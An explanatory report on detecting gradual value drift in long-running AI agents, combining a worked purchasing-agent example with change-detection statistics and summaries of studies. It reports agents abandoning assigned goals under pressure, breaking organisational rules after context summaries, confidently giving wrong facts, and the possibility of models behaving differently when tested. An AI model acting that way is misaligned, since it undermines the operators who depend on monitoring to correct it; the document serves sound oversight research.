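# Detecting slow value drift in long-running AI agents when the baseline also moves

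## What value drift is and what a baseline is for

Value drift in an AI agent is a lasting change in how the agent resolves the same kind of conflict between aims, whatever the cause. It matters most in long-running agents, which act through tools over days or months and carry memory or context from one task to the next. Such an agent can change so gradually that no single day's work looks wrong. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) names this as a main obstacle to measurement, because goals can shift gradually with only subtle changes in behaviour.

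To notice the change, someone has to compare the agent's current behaviour with a baseline, which is a record of how the agent used to behave or a standard for how it ought to behave. But the people in charge have to update the baseline as tasks, tools and models change, and an update can incorporate the drift that the baseline should reveal.

### An agent that buys parts

Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes how long-running agents usually work. The agent is idle most of the time. An event wakes it, it does some work, saves information about what happened and goes idle again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The agent may read on Tuesday what it saved on Monday, so its behaviour can change even if nobody changes the underlying model.

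*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes a realistic case, an agent that orders stock for a manufacturer. When a part runs low, the agent collects quotes and picks a supplier. Once a manager approves the price, it places the order and tracks it until delivery. One order can take weeks, and in the meantime the supplier may raise the price or stop answering.

Suppose a large company uses an AI purchasing agent that makes 400 decisions a day in which a lower price conflicts with the company's supplier-safety rule. The rule allows exceptions, so the agent has to use judgment, and it puts price first in 20% of these decisions. The company reviewed and accepted this rate when it deployed the agent.

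### What counts as drift

The definition concerns how the agent chooses in a given situation, and statisticians who study data streams have a notation for this. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) separates a change in the inputs, p(X), called "virtual" drift, from a change in the response to a given input, p(y|X), called "real" drift. For the purchasing agent, X is the order with its competing offers and y is the offer the agent takes. Value drift is a lasting change in p(y|X) in situations where price and safety conflict, provided that the agent is as able as before to do what it sets out to do.

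In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) treated a value as a distribution of responses. They put 550 value-laden questions to language models at successive points in training. They defined a model's value on a topic as its average probabilities of supporting, opposing or staying neutral, and measured drift as the change in those probabilities between two points. In one small model, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 during a single phase of training. The purchasing agent has already been trained, but the same calculation applies to its choices.

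The term "value drift" overlaps with others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses "disposition drift" for a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. "Goal drift" usually means departure from an objective the agent was given in writing. None of these terms implies that a change is welcome or unwelcome. If the company decides to apply the safety rule less strictly to office furniture and the agent follows suit, the agent's choices have changed, but the change is authorised, meaning that the responsible people intended or approved it.

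Three other things can move the purchasing agent's 20% and look like drift on a chart.

The overall rate may change because the orders change. Suppose the agent puts price first in 10% of conflicts where the saving is small and in 40% where it is large. If a third of the conflicts involve a large saving, the overall rate is 20%. If a steel shortage then widens the gaps between quotes, so that half the conflicts involve a large saving, the overall rate rises to 25%, even though the agent treats each kind of order as before.

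The agent may also lose a skill. Suppose suppliers switch to a new format of safety certificate and the agent misreads it. More orders go to unsafe suppliers, though the agent weighs safety as heavily as before. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) encountered this ambiguity in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave coding agents a written instruction that favoured one value over another and counted violations by searching the code for predefined patterns. In one condition the count rose over time for two models, but a second check, by a language model that looked for deliberate violations, did not confirm the rise. Saebo and colleagues suggest that those agents may simply have failed to carry out the instruction.

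The last of the three is chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Kaplan therefore begins with what he calls a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model to measure how much apparent drift shows up when the true amount is zero. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) used a similar control, measuring randomness with repeated answers on the same day before comparing answers across 25 days. Mistral still moved further from its earlier answers than the other models did, mostly because of a single change to its system in the middle of the month.

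### How small a slow drift is

For the purchasing agent, chance is easy to quantify. If each of the 400 decisions goes to price independently with probability 0.2, the daily rate has a standard deviation of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02,

or 2 percentage points. On about two days in three the rate will fall between 18% and 22% with nothing wrong at all. (Real decisions are not fully independent, since one supplier's discount can sway thirty orders at once, so the true scatter is probably somewhat wider.)

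If the underlying rate then rises by 0.02 percentage points a day, one hundredth of a standard deviation, it reaches 20.14% after a week. That change is too small to see in daily figures that vary by 2 points. After a year the rate is about 27%, and the agent has put price first roughly 5,300 more times than it would have at the old rate.

Cerqueira and colleagues call this kind of change *incremental*, meaning that the behaviour evolves continuously, with no distinct state before and after. Their benchmark of 14 detection methods covers abrupt changes and transitions between two fixed states, but not incremental drift. A good score on it is therefore only indirect evidence that a method would detect the purchasing agent's drift.

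The drift becomes visible when the averages being compared are far apart in time. From one week's average to the next, the expected rise is 0.14 points, while chance alone produces differences of about 1 point. Between two 30-day averages six months apart, the expected rise is 3.6 points, and chance produces differences of only about half a point. The day-to-day noise is the same in both cases, and only the baseline differs.

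### What behaviour can say about values

A rise from 20% to 27% is a change in the agent's choices. Whether the agent now cares less about safety is a separate question, and there are proofs that no one can answer it from behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat an agent as a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. They prove that for any pattern of behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. An agent that wants low prices and pursues them competently can place exactly the same orders as one that wants high prices and reliably picks what it likes least. They argue that a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the second description, since reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost no complexity.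 Inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour therefore requires an assumption about how competent it is, and that assumption has to come from outside the data.

Even if we assume an agent is competent, its past choices only narrow down what it will do in a new setting, often not enough to rule out any option. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes an agent that chooses optimally and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where people have observed it. For a medical system that picks treatments, the paper constructs two internal models of the world that fit all the observations equally well but favour opposite treatments once a second drug fixes the patients' blood pressure.

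Asking the agent whether its values have drifted does not solve this problem because, as Kaplan points out, a model's description of itself comes from the same parameters that may have changed. He also found that steady behaviour can hide a changed inclination. He trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning switched off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A model that can tell test questions from real ones, and treats them differently, could defeat behavioural measurement altogether.

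It is therefore sensible to limit claims about drift to the agent's behavior. Arike and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as if it had goals because doing so yields useful predictions, and they make no claims about internal states. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, similarly defines "persona drift" as a change in observable responses relative to matched reference contexts. The company with the purchasing agent can still establish that the agent now settles a certain conflict differently, which is reason enough to investigate.

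### What to compare with

The most obvious baseline is the agent's own past behaviour. The company measures a rate of 20% in the agent's first month and compares later months with it. This baseline is an anchor if the company fixes it at a known date and never lets it update automatically, and a moving baseline if the company keeps re-estimating it from recent behaviour.

Alternatively, the company can keep a frozen copy of an earlier version of the agent, give it today's orders and compare its choices with the current agent's. This controls for the steel shortage, because both versions get the same quotes. *Drift No More?* (2025) used a related method for long conversations. Its reference was a separate model, GPT-4.1, which served as a "stable, external anchor" and barely diverged from itself over ten turns, though that is a short test compared with a deployment of several months.

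The baseline can also be a written standard. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) counts any divergence from the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, as drift. The advantage of a written standard is that it does not depend on the agent having behaved well at the start. An agent that wrongly ignored the safety rule in 20% of cases from its first day would look steady against its own past. However, a rule that allows exceptions rarely states how many are too many, so a gradual rise in exceptions may not violate its wording.

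None of these can stay fixed for ever. Last January's record contains no orders for a product line that the company launched in June, and it reflects the model in use at the time. Expectations about an agent become outdated in the same way as the software around a model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example from that software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit, so engineers built in a correction. Claude Opus 4.5 did not show this behaviour, so the correction was no longer needed.

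A frozen copy cannot use tools introduced after the freeze. If a company rents its model, the "old" copy may also change along with the new one because, as Kaplan notes, providers update models under unchanged names. Written rules also need amending when the law changes or the company starts buying something the drafters didn't anticipate. Yet a baseline that simply follows the agent's recent behaviour can incorporate the drift and so hide it, a failure known as absorption.

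### False alarms and delay

Using a baseline requires deciding how large a departure from it should raise an alarm. The mathematics for this decision grew out of factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, according to *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011), and is based on two quantities.

A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. The average run length is the mean number of observations before an alarm; with no change present, it is the mean time between false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, write this as E<sub>∞</sub>[τ], where τ is the time of the alarm and the subscript means that no change occurs. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate. Page proposed measuring the risk of false alarms this way in 1954, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work.

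Detection delay is the time from the start of a change to the alarm. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes a common version that averages the delay only over cases with no alarm before the change, because an alarm that early hasn't detected anything.

The threshold of any fixed test trades faster detection against fewer false alarms. Xie and colleagues show this on a simulated series whose mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too little to see by eye. They apply a cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which adds up deviations from the baseline and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. With the threshold at 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the shift. Lowering it to 1 would catch the shift sooner, but it also causes a false alarm at observation 112.

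The purchasing agent shows what the trade costs. Take the crudest possible test, an alarm on any day when the rate exceeds a fixed limit, and treat the daily rate as normally distributed:

| Alarm limit | Mean time between false alarms, no drift | Mean time to alarm, drift of 0.02 points a day |
|---|---|---|
| 24% (2 standard deviations above 20%) | about 44 days | about 27 days |
| 26% (3 standard deviations above 20%) | about 740 days | about 92 days |

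With the lower limit, a healthy agent triggers an alarm about every six weeks and a drifting one about every four, so a single alarm is little help in telling which kind the company has. An alarm at the higher limit is much stronger evidence of drift, but the company waits three months for it. A better test can reduce this tradeoff between speed and reliability but cannot eliminate it.

For slow drift, it also matters when we start counting the delay in detection. When a change unfolds over a period, Cerqueira and colleagues base the deadline for a valid detection on the end of the transition, so an alarm at any point during the transition counts as in time. This works for a change that finishes, but the purchasing agent's drift has no foreseeable end, so no alarm could ever be late under such a rule. Delay can instead be counted from the first day of the drift. Each day adds 0.02 percentage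 points to the rate at which the agent puts price first. After 92 days, the rate is 21.8%, and the agent has put price first about 340 more times than it would have without the drift.

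## How agents have been observed to drift

Almost all the evidence on how agents drift comes from short simulations, most of them 8 to 64 steps long. They are still useful for designing a monitor, since they show what shapes a change can take over time. The shape matters because a test that detects a sudden change within days may need months to detect a gradual change of the same size.

### A fund manager under pressure

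Arike and colleagues put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions gave it one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each stock served only one of the two goals, so the agent could not pursue both. In each simulated quarter, the agent received new prices and traded.

In one experiment, the agent worked under pressure for 30 steps. It received news of rivals doing better, emails from unhappy stakeholders and distracting technical questions. Once it began buying the wrong stocks, it also received articles praising the fund's strategy. None of these messages told it to change its goal.

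To score drift, Arike and colleagues took the share of the available money that the agent put into stocks that suited its goal. They compared this share in a run with pressure, φ<sub>e</sub>, with the share in a run without it, φ<sub>b</sub>:

drift score = max(0, φ<sub>b</sub> − φ<sub>e</sub>).

If the agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Scores were averaged over 20 random seeds, which determined details such as the emails the agent received.

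Two properties of this score complicate its use for monitoring. It sets any movement towards the goal to zero before averaging, so chance differences between runs cannot cancel out, and an agent that has not changed can still average slightly above zero. The score is also cumulative, so a sudden reversal in behaviour shows up as a gradual rise. Suppose an agent buys only suitable stocks for ten quarters and only unsuitable ones afterwards, with the same budget each quarter, while its undisturbed counterpart always buys suitable ones. The score is 0.5 after 20 quarters and 0.67 after 30.

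All four models drifted. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents that were supposed to pursue profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those supposed to cut emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, had the highest scores in the profit version. Telling the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

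In a harder experiment, the agent pursued profit for 2 to 64 steps as a temporary means to an end, then had to notice that this phase was over and return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, never buying the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, even when the first phase had filled about 90,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

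The agents were worse at undoing old decisions than at making new ones. Arike and colleagues separately scored how much of the unsuitable portfolio an agent failed to sell. This score was consistently higher than the one for purchases, and even Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reached 0.72 in the most difficult condition. The purchasing agent could fail in the same way by choosing safe suppliers for new orders while letting contracts with unsafe ones renew. If the 400 daily decisions don't include renewals, this failure will not change the 20% rate.

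Arike and colleagues also tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the first phase with one meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. Clearing the agent's history while leaving its portfolio intact also removed the trend. But when they filled the history with nonsense replies, drift grew with the number of replies. They conclude that agents tend to continue the pattern of behaviour in their own history, although most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant. If they are right, drift can reinforce itself, because each decision favouring price that stays in the purchasing agent's history makes the next one a little more likely.

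### Drift inherited from another model

Menon and colleagues repeated the simulation with newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and two versions each of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of which reasons at length before acting. They used 10 random seeds per trading experiment, and a score that describes the portfolio at step t alone:

GD<sub>t</sub> = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A<sub>t</sub> − M<sub>t</sub>) / B<sub>t</sub>

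A<sub>t</sub> is the money in suitable stocks, M<sub>t</sub> the money in unsuitable ones and B<sub>t</sub> the total budget. The score is 0 when everything is in suitable stocks and 1 when everything is in unsuitable ones. Unlike the cumulative score, it can return to zero if the agent recovers.

Over 30 steps of pressure, every newer model showed zero drift apart from small fluctuations, and only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models continue a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini, both steady on their own, generally moved further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently followed the right goal.

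A longer inherited history caused more drift. In a goal-switching version, GPT-4o-mini pursued the temporary goal for 16 or 32 steps, then continued for 10 steps after the switch before a newer model took over. After the 16-step phase, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini consistently returned to zero drift within 10 steps. After the 32-step phase, only GPT-5.1 did. The others put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones, the same failure Arike and colleagues had found.

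Models can also pick up a pattern from their own earlier actions. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed its instructions to demand lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude consistently kept pursuing profit. If the company tightened its supplier-safety rule and the purchasing agent similarly ignored the change, the chart of its price-first rate would stay flat at 20%.

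The effect also depends on the job. In a hospital variant, run with 5 seeds, the agent had to order a queue of emergency patients so that insured patients came first, while messages and simulated deaths pushed it to put the sickest first. Drift was the number of patient pairs in the wrong order, divided by the maximum possible. Most models resisted 45 steps of this pressure, though less steadily than in the trading simulation. When they took over from a drifted GPT-4o-mini, all but Qwen3-235B largely recovered. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. A company therefore can't assume that a model that handles a takeover well in one job will do so in another.

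### Changes that come through memory

The company with the purchasing agent creates such a takeover whenever it upgrades the model and keeps the agent's notes. The notes also deteriorate. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, ran ten memory systems through 50 simulated sessions, and up to 200 in some experiments, and periodically asked about facts from earlier sessions. They measured memory rather than preferences, but a failing memory can also change what the purchasing agent orders.

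Some of this "aging" is gradual. The simplest system keeps the whole record and searches it for relevant passages. Between sessions 8 and 50, its accuracy on facts that had never changed fell by 37 percentage points, because similar entries displaced the right one in the search results. The fall was just as large with the newer GPT-6-luna as with GPT-4o-mini. The agent rarely said that it didn't know, at least with GPT-4o-mini, and increasingly gave someone else's details instead. A purchasing agent with this problem might judge one supplier by another's safety record without expressing doubt.

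Agents can also lose stored facts abruptly when the model that maintains their memory is replaced. Zhu and colleagues made this change at session 30 and compared the result with a run that kept the old model. Systems that store the raw record lost nothing, but those that keep rewriting their notes to save space sometimes lost a great deal. In the worst case, which involved Claude Haiku 4.5, the loss of stored facts was 64 percentage points greater than in the run that kept the old model. Using a stronger replacement did not reliably prevent losses, since some stronger models discarded more when they took over.

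An agent can also suddenly stop following a rule even though its model has not changed. Long-running agents periodically replace the older part of their working text with a short summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as a $100 limit on purchases, filled the session with routine work and then made a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule with the full text in view. After a single summary, they broke it in 30% of episodes overall and in 43% of those with the purchase limit, usually because the summary had left out the rule. In 81 episodes that Chen examined more closely, the models never broke the rule in the 18 where the summary had kept it, but did so in 40% of the 63 where it had not.

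Violations of rules specific to one organisation rose by 50 points, compared with 6 points for norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not deleting a live database. The supplier-safety rule is one of these organisation-specific rules, so it matters where the company keeps it. In a smaller test, Chen found that violations did not increase when the rule was in the protected standing instructions, but rose by 45 points when it was an entry in the agent's memory. Putting the rule back into the text after each summary brought violations back to zero.

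Memories can also influence tasks to which they don't apply. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, stored personal preferences such as cost-consciousness in the memories of eight models, then gave the models professional tasks to which the preferences were irrelevant. The models chose worse tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. The experiment compared memories rather than points in time, so it doesn't show change over time. But if managers' remarks about saving money accumulate in the purchasing agent's notes, many small effects of this kind could add up to gradual drift.

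An agent that orders from an unsafe supplier may have lost the rule against doing so, or it may be applying the rule to the wrong supplier. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, calls the first failure commitment drift and the second binding drift, and tried to separate them in an agent that plays puzzle games. A conventional program stored the agent's plan and checked its targets. When Arjmandi switched off the plan store, the agent's rate of abandoning the plan rose from 0.00 to 1.00, while its rate of acting on the wrong object stayed at 0.00.

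That result is less impressive than it looks. Without the store, the agent never saw the plan Arjmandi scored it against, so it is not surprising that it did something else. The wrong-object rate had little chance to rise, because the program still checked every target. The comparison covers one game with three seeds, one of which produced no score, and the agent completed no levels in 52 runs. The distinction is still useful for finding the cause of an alarm, because the two failures need different repairs.

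### Sudden changes behind a smooth average

Saebo and colleagues report the clearest example of gradual drift. In one experiment, they instructed coding agents to favour speed over security, while comments in the code contained arguments for security. Each agent did 12 tasks in random order. GPT-5 mini did not violate its instructions at first, but by the ninth task it was violating them in all ten runs. A second check, for deliberate violations, showed the same trend.

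This agent drifted towards security. Across the experiments, agents abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy much more readily than ones that supported them, although Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy under pressure. The purchasing agent could likewise start paying for more safety than the rule requires. A monitor that checks only for rises in the price-first rate would miss this.

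A curve like this one is an average over ten runs, and on each task an agent either violates its instructions or does not. The curve would look smooth whether the agents each changed gradually or each flipped once, at different times. There is some evidence for flips, since nearly every run followed one goal or the other completely when Menon and colleagues reversed the instructions. The purchasing agent's rate could also hide flips. If its habits flip in one product category after another, the overall rate will climb smoothly, and a chart for each category would show the change much sooner.

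*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) studied single flips in agents' behavior using a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or hold out for a larger one. Agents took the small reward in about one in six of the 84,540 runs, which covered eight models.

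Bogdanov and colleagues analysed the results with survival analysis, a set of methods for studying how long it takes until something happens. Its central quantity is the hazard, the probability that an agent gives in at a given step if it has held out until then. The hazard is the right quantity to watch for drift because the share of agents that have given in can only grow, even if the agents themselves don't change. With a constant hazard of just under 1% per step, about one in six agents would give in within 20 steps. Bogdanov and colleagues also list an "initial" rate of 6.2%, which suggests that more than a third of the failures came right at the start, too early to count as drift.

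The agents' explanations did change over time. In the first six steps, 43% of the agents that gave in cited craving or impulse. In the last six, only 16% did, while 42% cited costs and benefits and 20% cited fatigue. Explanations can also change when behaviour does not. Letting agents see what their peers were doing had almost no effect on how many gave in, but 5% of those that did then cited their peers. A monitor that reads the purchasing agent's reasons could therefore raise an alarm even though the agent's orders have not changed.

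### Plateaus and reversals

Drift does not have to continue indefinitely. *Drift No More?* followed three openly available models through conversations of about ten turns in which they played customers of a shop or an airline. At each turn, the researchers measured how far the model's predictions of the next word diverged from those of GPT-4.1. The divergence, D<sub>t</sub>, fluctuated around a stable level. They explained this with a pull back towards equilibrium and fitted a straight line to the changes from turn to turn:

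D<sub>t+1</sub> − D<sub>t</sub> = a + b D<sub>t</sub> + noise

If b is negative, divergence tends to shrink when it is above −a/b and grow when it is below. For Llama 3.1 8B, −a/b was 20.4.

This is fairly weak evidence for a plateau. Pure noise around a fixed level also gives a negative b, and in a series of ten points, so does a random walk in many cases, even though it has no tendency to return to any level. The divergence also stayed within a narrow band from the early turns onwards, so the experiment mostly shows a steady level, with little of the rise that should come before a plateau. Some of that divergence presumably reflects permanent differences between each model and GPT-4.1.

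The evidence that drift can reverse is better. When the researchers reminded the models of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7, divergence dropped immediately in most cases, though the drift sometimes resumed. The estimated level for Llama 3.1 8B fell to 17.6. *ContextEcho* found that inserting one exchange into long coding sessions restored the model's original manner, but summarising the history did not reliably do so. However, the paper's main comparison rests on a single session, and the inserted exchange made models more compliant in general, so it may have hidden the drift rather than reversed it.

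### Four shapes in one chart

The table applies the shapes to the purchasing agent, with invented figures.

| Shape | Closest evidence | The agent's price-first rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual slope | Saebo and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues | Rises by 0.02 points a day, from 20% to 23.6% after 180 days |
| Step after a handover or update | Menon and colleagues; Chen | 20% one day, 24% the next |
| Rise to a plateau | *Drift No More?*, weakly | Rises from 20% to 23% in the first month, then stays there |
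| Reversible swing | *Drift No More?*; *ContextEcho* | Rises steadily from 20% to 24% over two weeks, then drops back when someone restates the rule, again and again |

The step is the easiest to catch. A weekly average has a standard deviation of about 0.76 points, so a rise of 4 points is obvious after one week, and the company knows when it upgraded the model. The plateau is visible from week to week only while the rate is rising. After that, the company can detect it only by comparing the current rate with a record from before the rise.

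Whether the company detects the swing depends on when it tests the agent. If it tests just after restating the rule, it will measure 20% every time, although the true average is 22% and the agent puts price first about 8 more times a day than it should. A single swing that ends for good is not value drift, but a recurring one raises the average for as long as it continues.

### Thirty steps and several months

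None of these experiments was nearly as long as months of real use. The main trading experiment lasted 30 decisions. The purchasing agent makes 400 relevant decisions a day, so it makes 30 in under two hours. The longest tests by Zhu and colleagues had 200 sessions, totaling only about 444,000 tokens of simulated dialogue.

Reports on agents that ran for weeks are rare. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a 23-day deployment in which the agent operated on 19 days. Its developers say that the agent maintained continuity between sessions and that people could reconstruct its decisions afterwards. They call their evidence limited, and a single agent could not show how common drift is. *Agent Drift* (2026) attributes a 42% fall in task success to drift, but that figure is a projection from a simulation.

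The effect sizes are also out of date, because newer generations have replaced Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, which Arike and colleagues tested, and the models that Menon and colleagues and Saebo and colleagues used. Newer models resisted direct pressure much better, but some still failed when they inherited a bad history, and the memory failures persisted in models as recent as GPT-6-luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

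A good result over 30 steps is also weak evidence against slow drift. At 0.02 points a day, the purchasing agent's rate rises by 0.0015 points in 30 decisions. Ten runs of 30 decisions give 300 observations, which is enough to estimate a rate of 20% only to within about 2.3 points either way.

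## Choosing which behaviour to measure

The company could measure many parts of the purchasing agent's behaviour, including the orders it places, the tools it calls, the approvals it requests and the reasons it writes down. The choice matters because no statistical test can recover information that the measured signal does not contain. A good signal's distribution shifts a lot, relative to its noise, when the agent's values change, and shifts little otherwise.

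### How much one decision reveals

Statisticians measure the first half of this criterion with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(x) is the probability of an outcome x before the change and q(x) its probability afterwards, the divergence is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x) / p(x)),

where log is the natural logarithm. This is the average amount of evidence for the change that each new observation adds once the change has happened. It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

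Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms are very rare, the best possible test has a worst-case mean delay of roughly

delay ≈ log(average run length) / D.

An alarm requires a certain amount of evidence, and each observation supplies an amount D, the divergence. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.3 to the evidence required, while halving D doubles the delay.

Suppose the company bans some suppliers, and the agent breaks this rule in 0.1% of its decisions. The company could monitor either these violations or how often the agent puts price before safety. The company accepts an average run length of 10,000 decisions, which is 25 days of work.

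| Signal | Change | Divergence per decision | Delay according to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule violations | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.00039 | about 23,800 decisions |
| Price-first choices | 20% to 25% | 0.0074 | about 1,250 decisions |

Each decision provides 19 times as much evidence of drift when the price-first rate rises from 20% to 25% as when the violation rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. The price-first rate grows by only a quarter, but that changes 50 decisions in 1,000, while doubling the violation rate changes one.

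The figure of 23,800 decisions can't be right, because a test that raises an alarm every 10,000 decisions when nothing is wrong will not take longer than that once violations have doubled. Lorden's rule becomes accurate only when the delay is short compared with the average run length. By a closer calculation, a CUSUM tuned to each change would take about 2,400 decisions to detect the change in violations and 450 to detect the change in price-first choices, or six days and one day. The change in violations therefore takes about five times as long to detect at this false-alarm rate, and the ratio approaches 19 as the company demands fewer false alarms. The alarm for violations would also rest on little evidence, since three violations within a few hundred decisions could set it off.

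For a small shift in a rate p, the divergence is approximately

D ≈ shift² / (2p(1 − p)),

so a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect. This is why slow drift is so hard to catch early. After the first week of the purchasing agent's slow drift, each decision carries a divergence of only about six millionths.

The delay also depends on how many observations a signal supplies each day. By the rule, a shift from 20% to 25% takes about three days to detect with 400 decisions a day, but two months with 20 test questions a day.

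The divergence measures only the first half of the criterion, the signal's sensitivity. If a steel shortage raises the price-first rate from 20% to 25%, the divergence is the same 0.0074 as if value drift had caused the rise, so the alarm comes just as fast. The company can make the signal more specific to value drift by counting conflicts with small and large savings separately.

### Nine candidates

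| Signal | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule violations | Clear breaches, such as an order from a banned supplier | Drift within the discretion that the rules allow | Low, if software can check the rule |
| Choices where aims conflict | A change in how the agent weighs price against safety | Conflicts that nobody thought to label | Moderate, since someone has to identify the conflicts |
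| Action and tool mix | New habits, including harmless ones | Changes that leave the totals as they were | Low, since the logs already exist |
| Omissions | Skipped safety checks, unsafe contracts left to renew | Anything absent from the list of expected actions | High, since someone has to maintain that list |
| Requests for approval | A growing tendency to act without asking | Bad choices that never needed approval | Low |
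| Stated reasons | A change in argument that precedes a change in action | Reasoning that the agent does not write down | Moderate, since a second model has to read them |
| Self-reports and value questionnaires | A change in how the agent describes itself | Any gap between words and actions | Low |
| Repeated probes | A different answer to the same situation | Behaviour that appears only outside tests | Moderate, since each round needs many answers |
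| Internal activations | A shift that the answers conceal | Values for which nobody has built a measure | High, since it requires access to the model's internals |

Choices where aims conflict are the closest match to value drift as defined here, so the company should probably monitor them most. The company should also investigate each rule violation, because a single order from a banned supplier can do serious harm, but violations are too rare to be a good statistical signal.

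Omissions are easy to overlook because logs don't record actions that didn't happen. The simulated fund managers that kept unsuitable stocks while buying suitable ones would have passed any check that covered only their purchases. To count omissions, the company needs a list of every case where the agent could have acted, such as all contracts with unsafe suppliers that came up for renewal this month.

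Even a small change in how often an agent requests approval can be informative. If the agent used to consult a manager in 5% of conflicts and now does so in 2.5%, the divergence is about 0.0080 per decision, slightly more than for the rise in price-first choices from 20% to 25%. But a fall in requests may mean that the agent has become more willing to act without approval, or that it has learned from past answers which exceptions the manager always approves.

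### Early warning from harmless actions

A change in values may show up in ordinary actions before it causes a violation. An agent that has begun to favour price might collect more quotes and open fewer safety records while still ordering only from permitted suppliers. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, propose an indicator for this purpose, which compares the observed mix of actions with the mix that an institution expects:

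M<sub>2</sub> = 1 − D<sub>JS</sub>(observed ‖ expected) / log 2

D<sub>JS</sub> is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. It cannot exceed log 2, so the indicator runs from 0, when the distributions do not overlap, to 1, when they are identical.

The researchers, who work at the bank Santander, tested the indicator in a simulation. At each of 300 steps, the simulated agents made 400 decisions among eight kinds of action, one of which was prohibited. One monitor calculated M<sub>2</sub> and another counted prohibited actions, and both had thresholds that gave false alarms in at most 5% of runs without drift. M<sub>2</sub> gave a median warning of 65 steps before an observable violation, and the count gave 12.

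Most of this advantage comes from how the researchers constructed the drift. For the first 70 steps, only the harmless actions changed in frequency, so the monitor that counted prohibited actions had nothing to detect. The prohibited action became more common only after that. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their agents were simple decision rules rather than language models. If real drift began with prohibited actions, M<sub>2</sub> would have no head start, and noise from the other seven categories would probably delay its detection of the drift.

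The indicator also needs careful scaling. If the company applied it to the purchasing agent's choices between price and safety, it would average about 0.9995 on a normal day of 400 decisions. After a rise from 20% to 25%, it would average about 0.997. That difference is too small to see on a dashboard that runs from 0 to 1, so the alarm threshold has to be based on the indicator's normal variation.

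A measure based only on totals can also miss a serious change. If the agent starts putting price first for brake parts and stops doing so in an equal number of cases for staplers, the overall mix stays the same.

### Reasons and self-reports

An agent's stated reasons could in principle give even earlier warning, because it might begin to argue for low prices before it acts on the argument, but the text is often unavailable. *Propensity Inference* (2026) had to limit its analysis of how often models mentioned being tested to models whose reasoning was consistently readable. For many others, only summaries or nothing was available.

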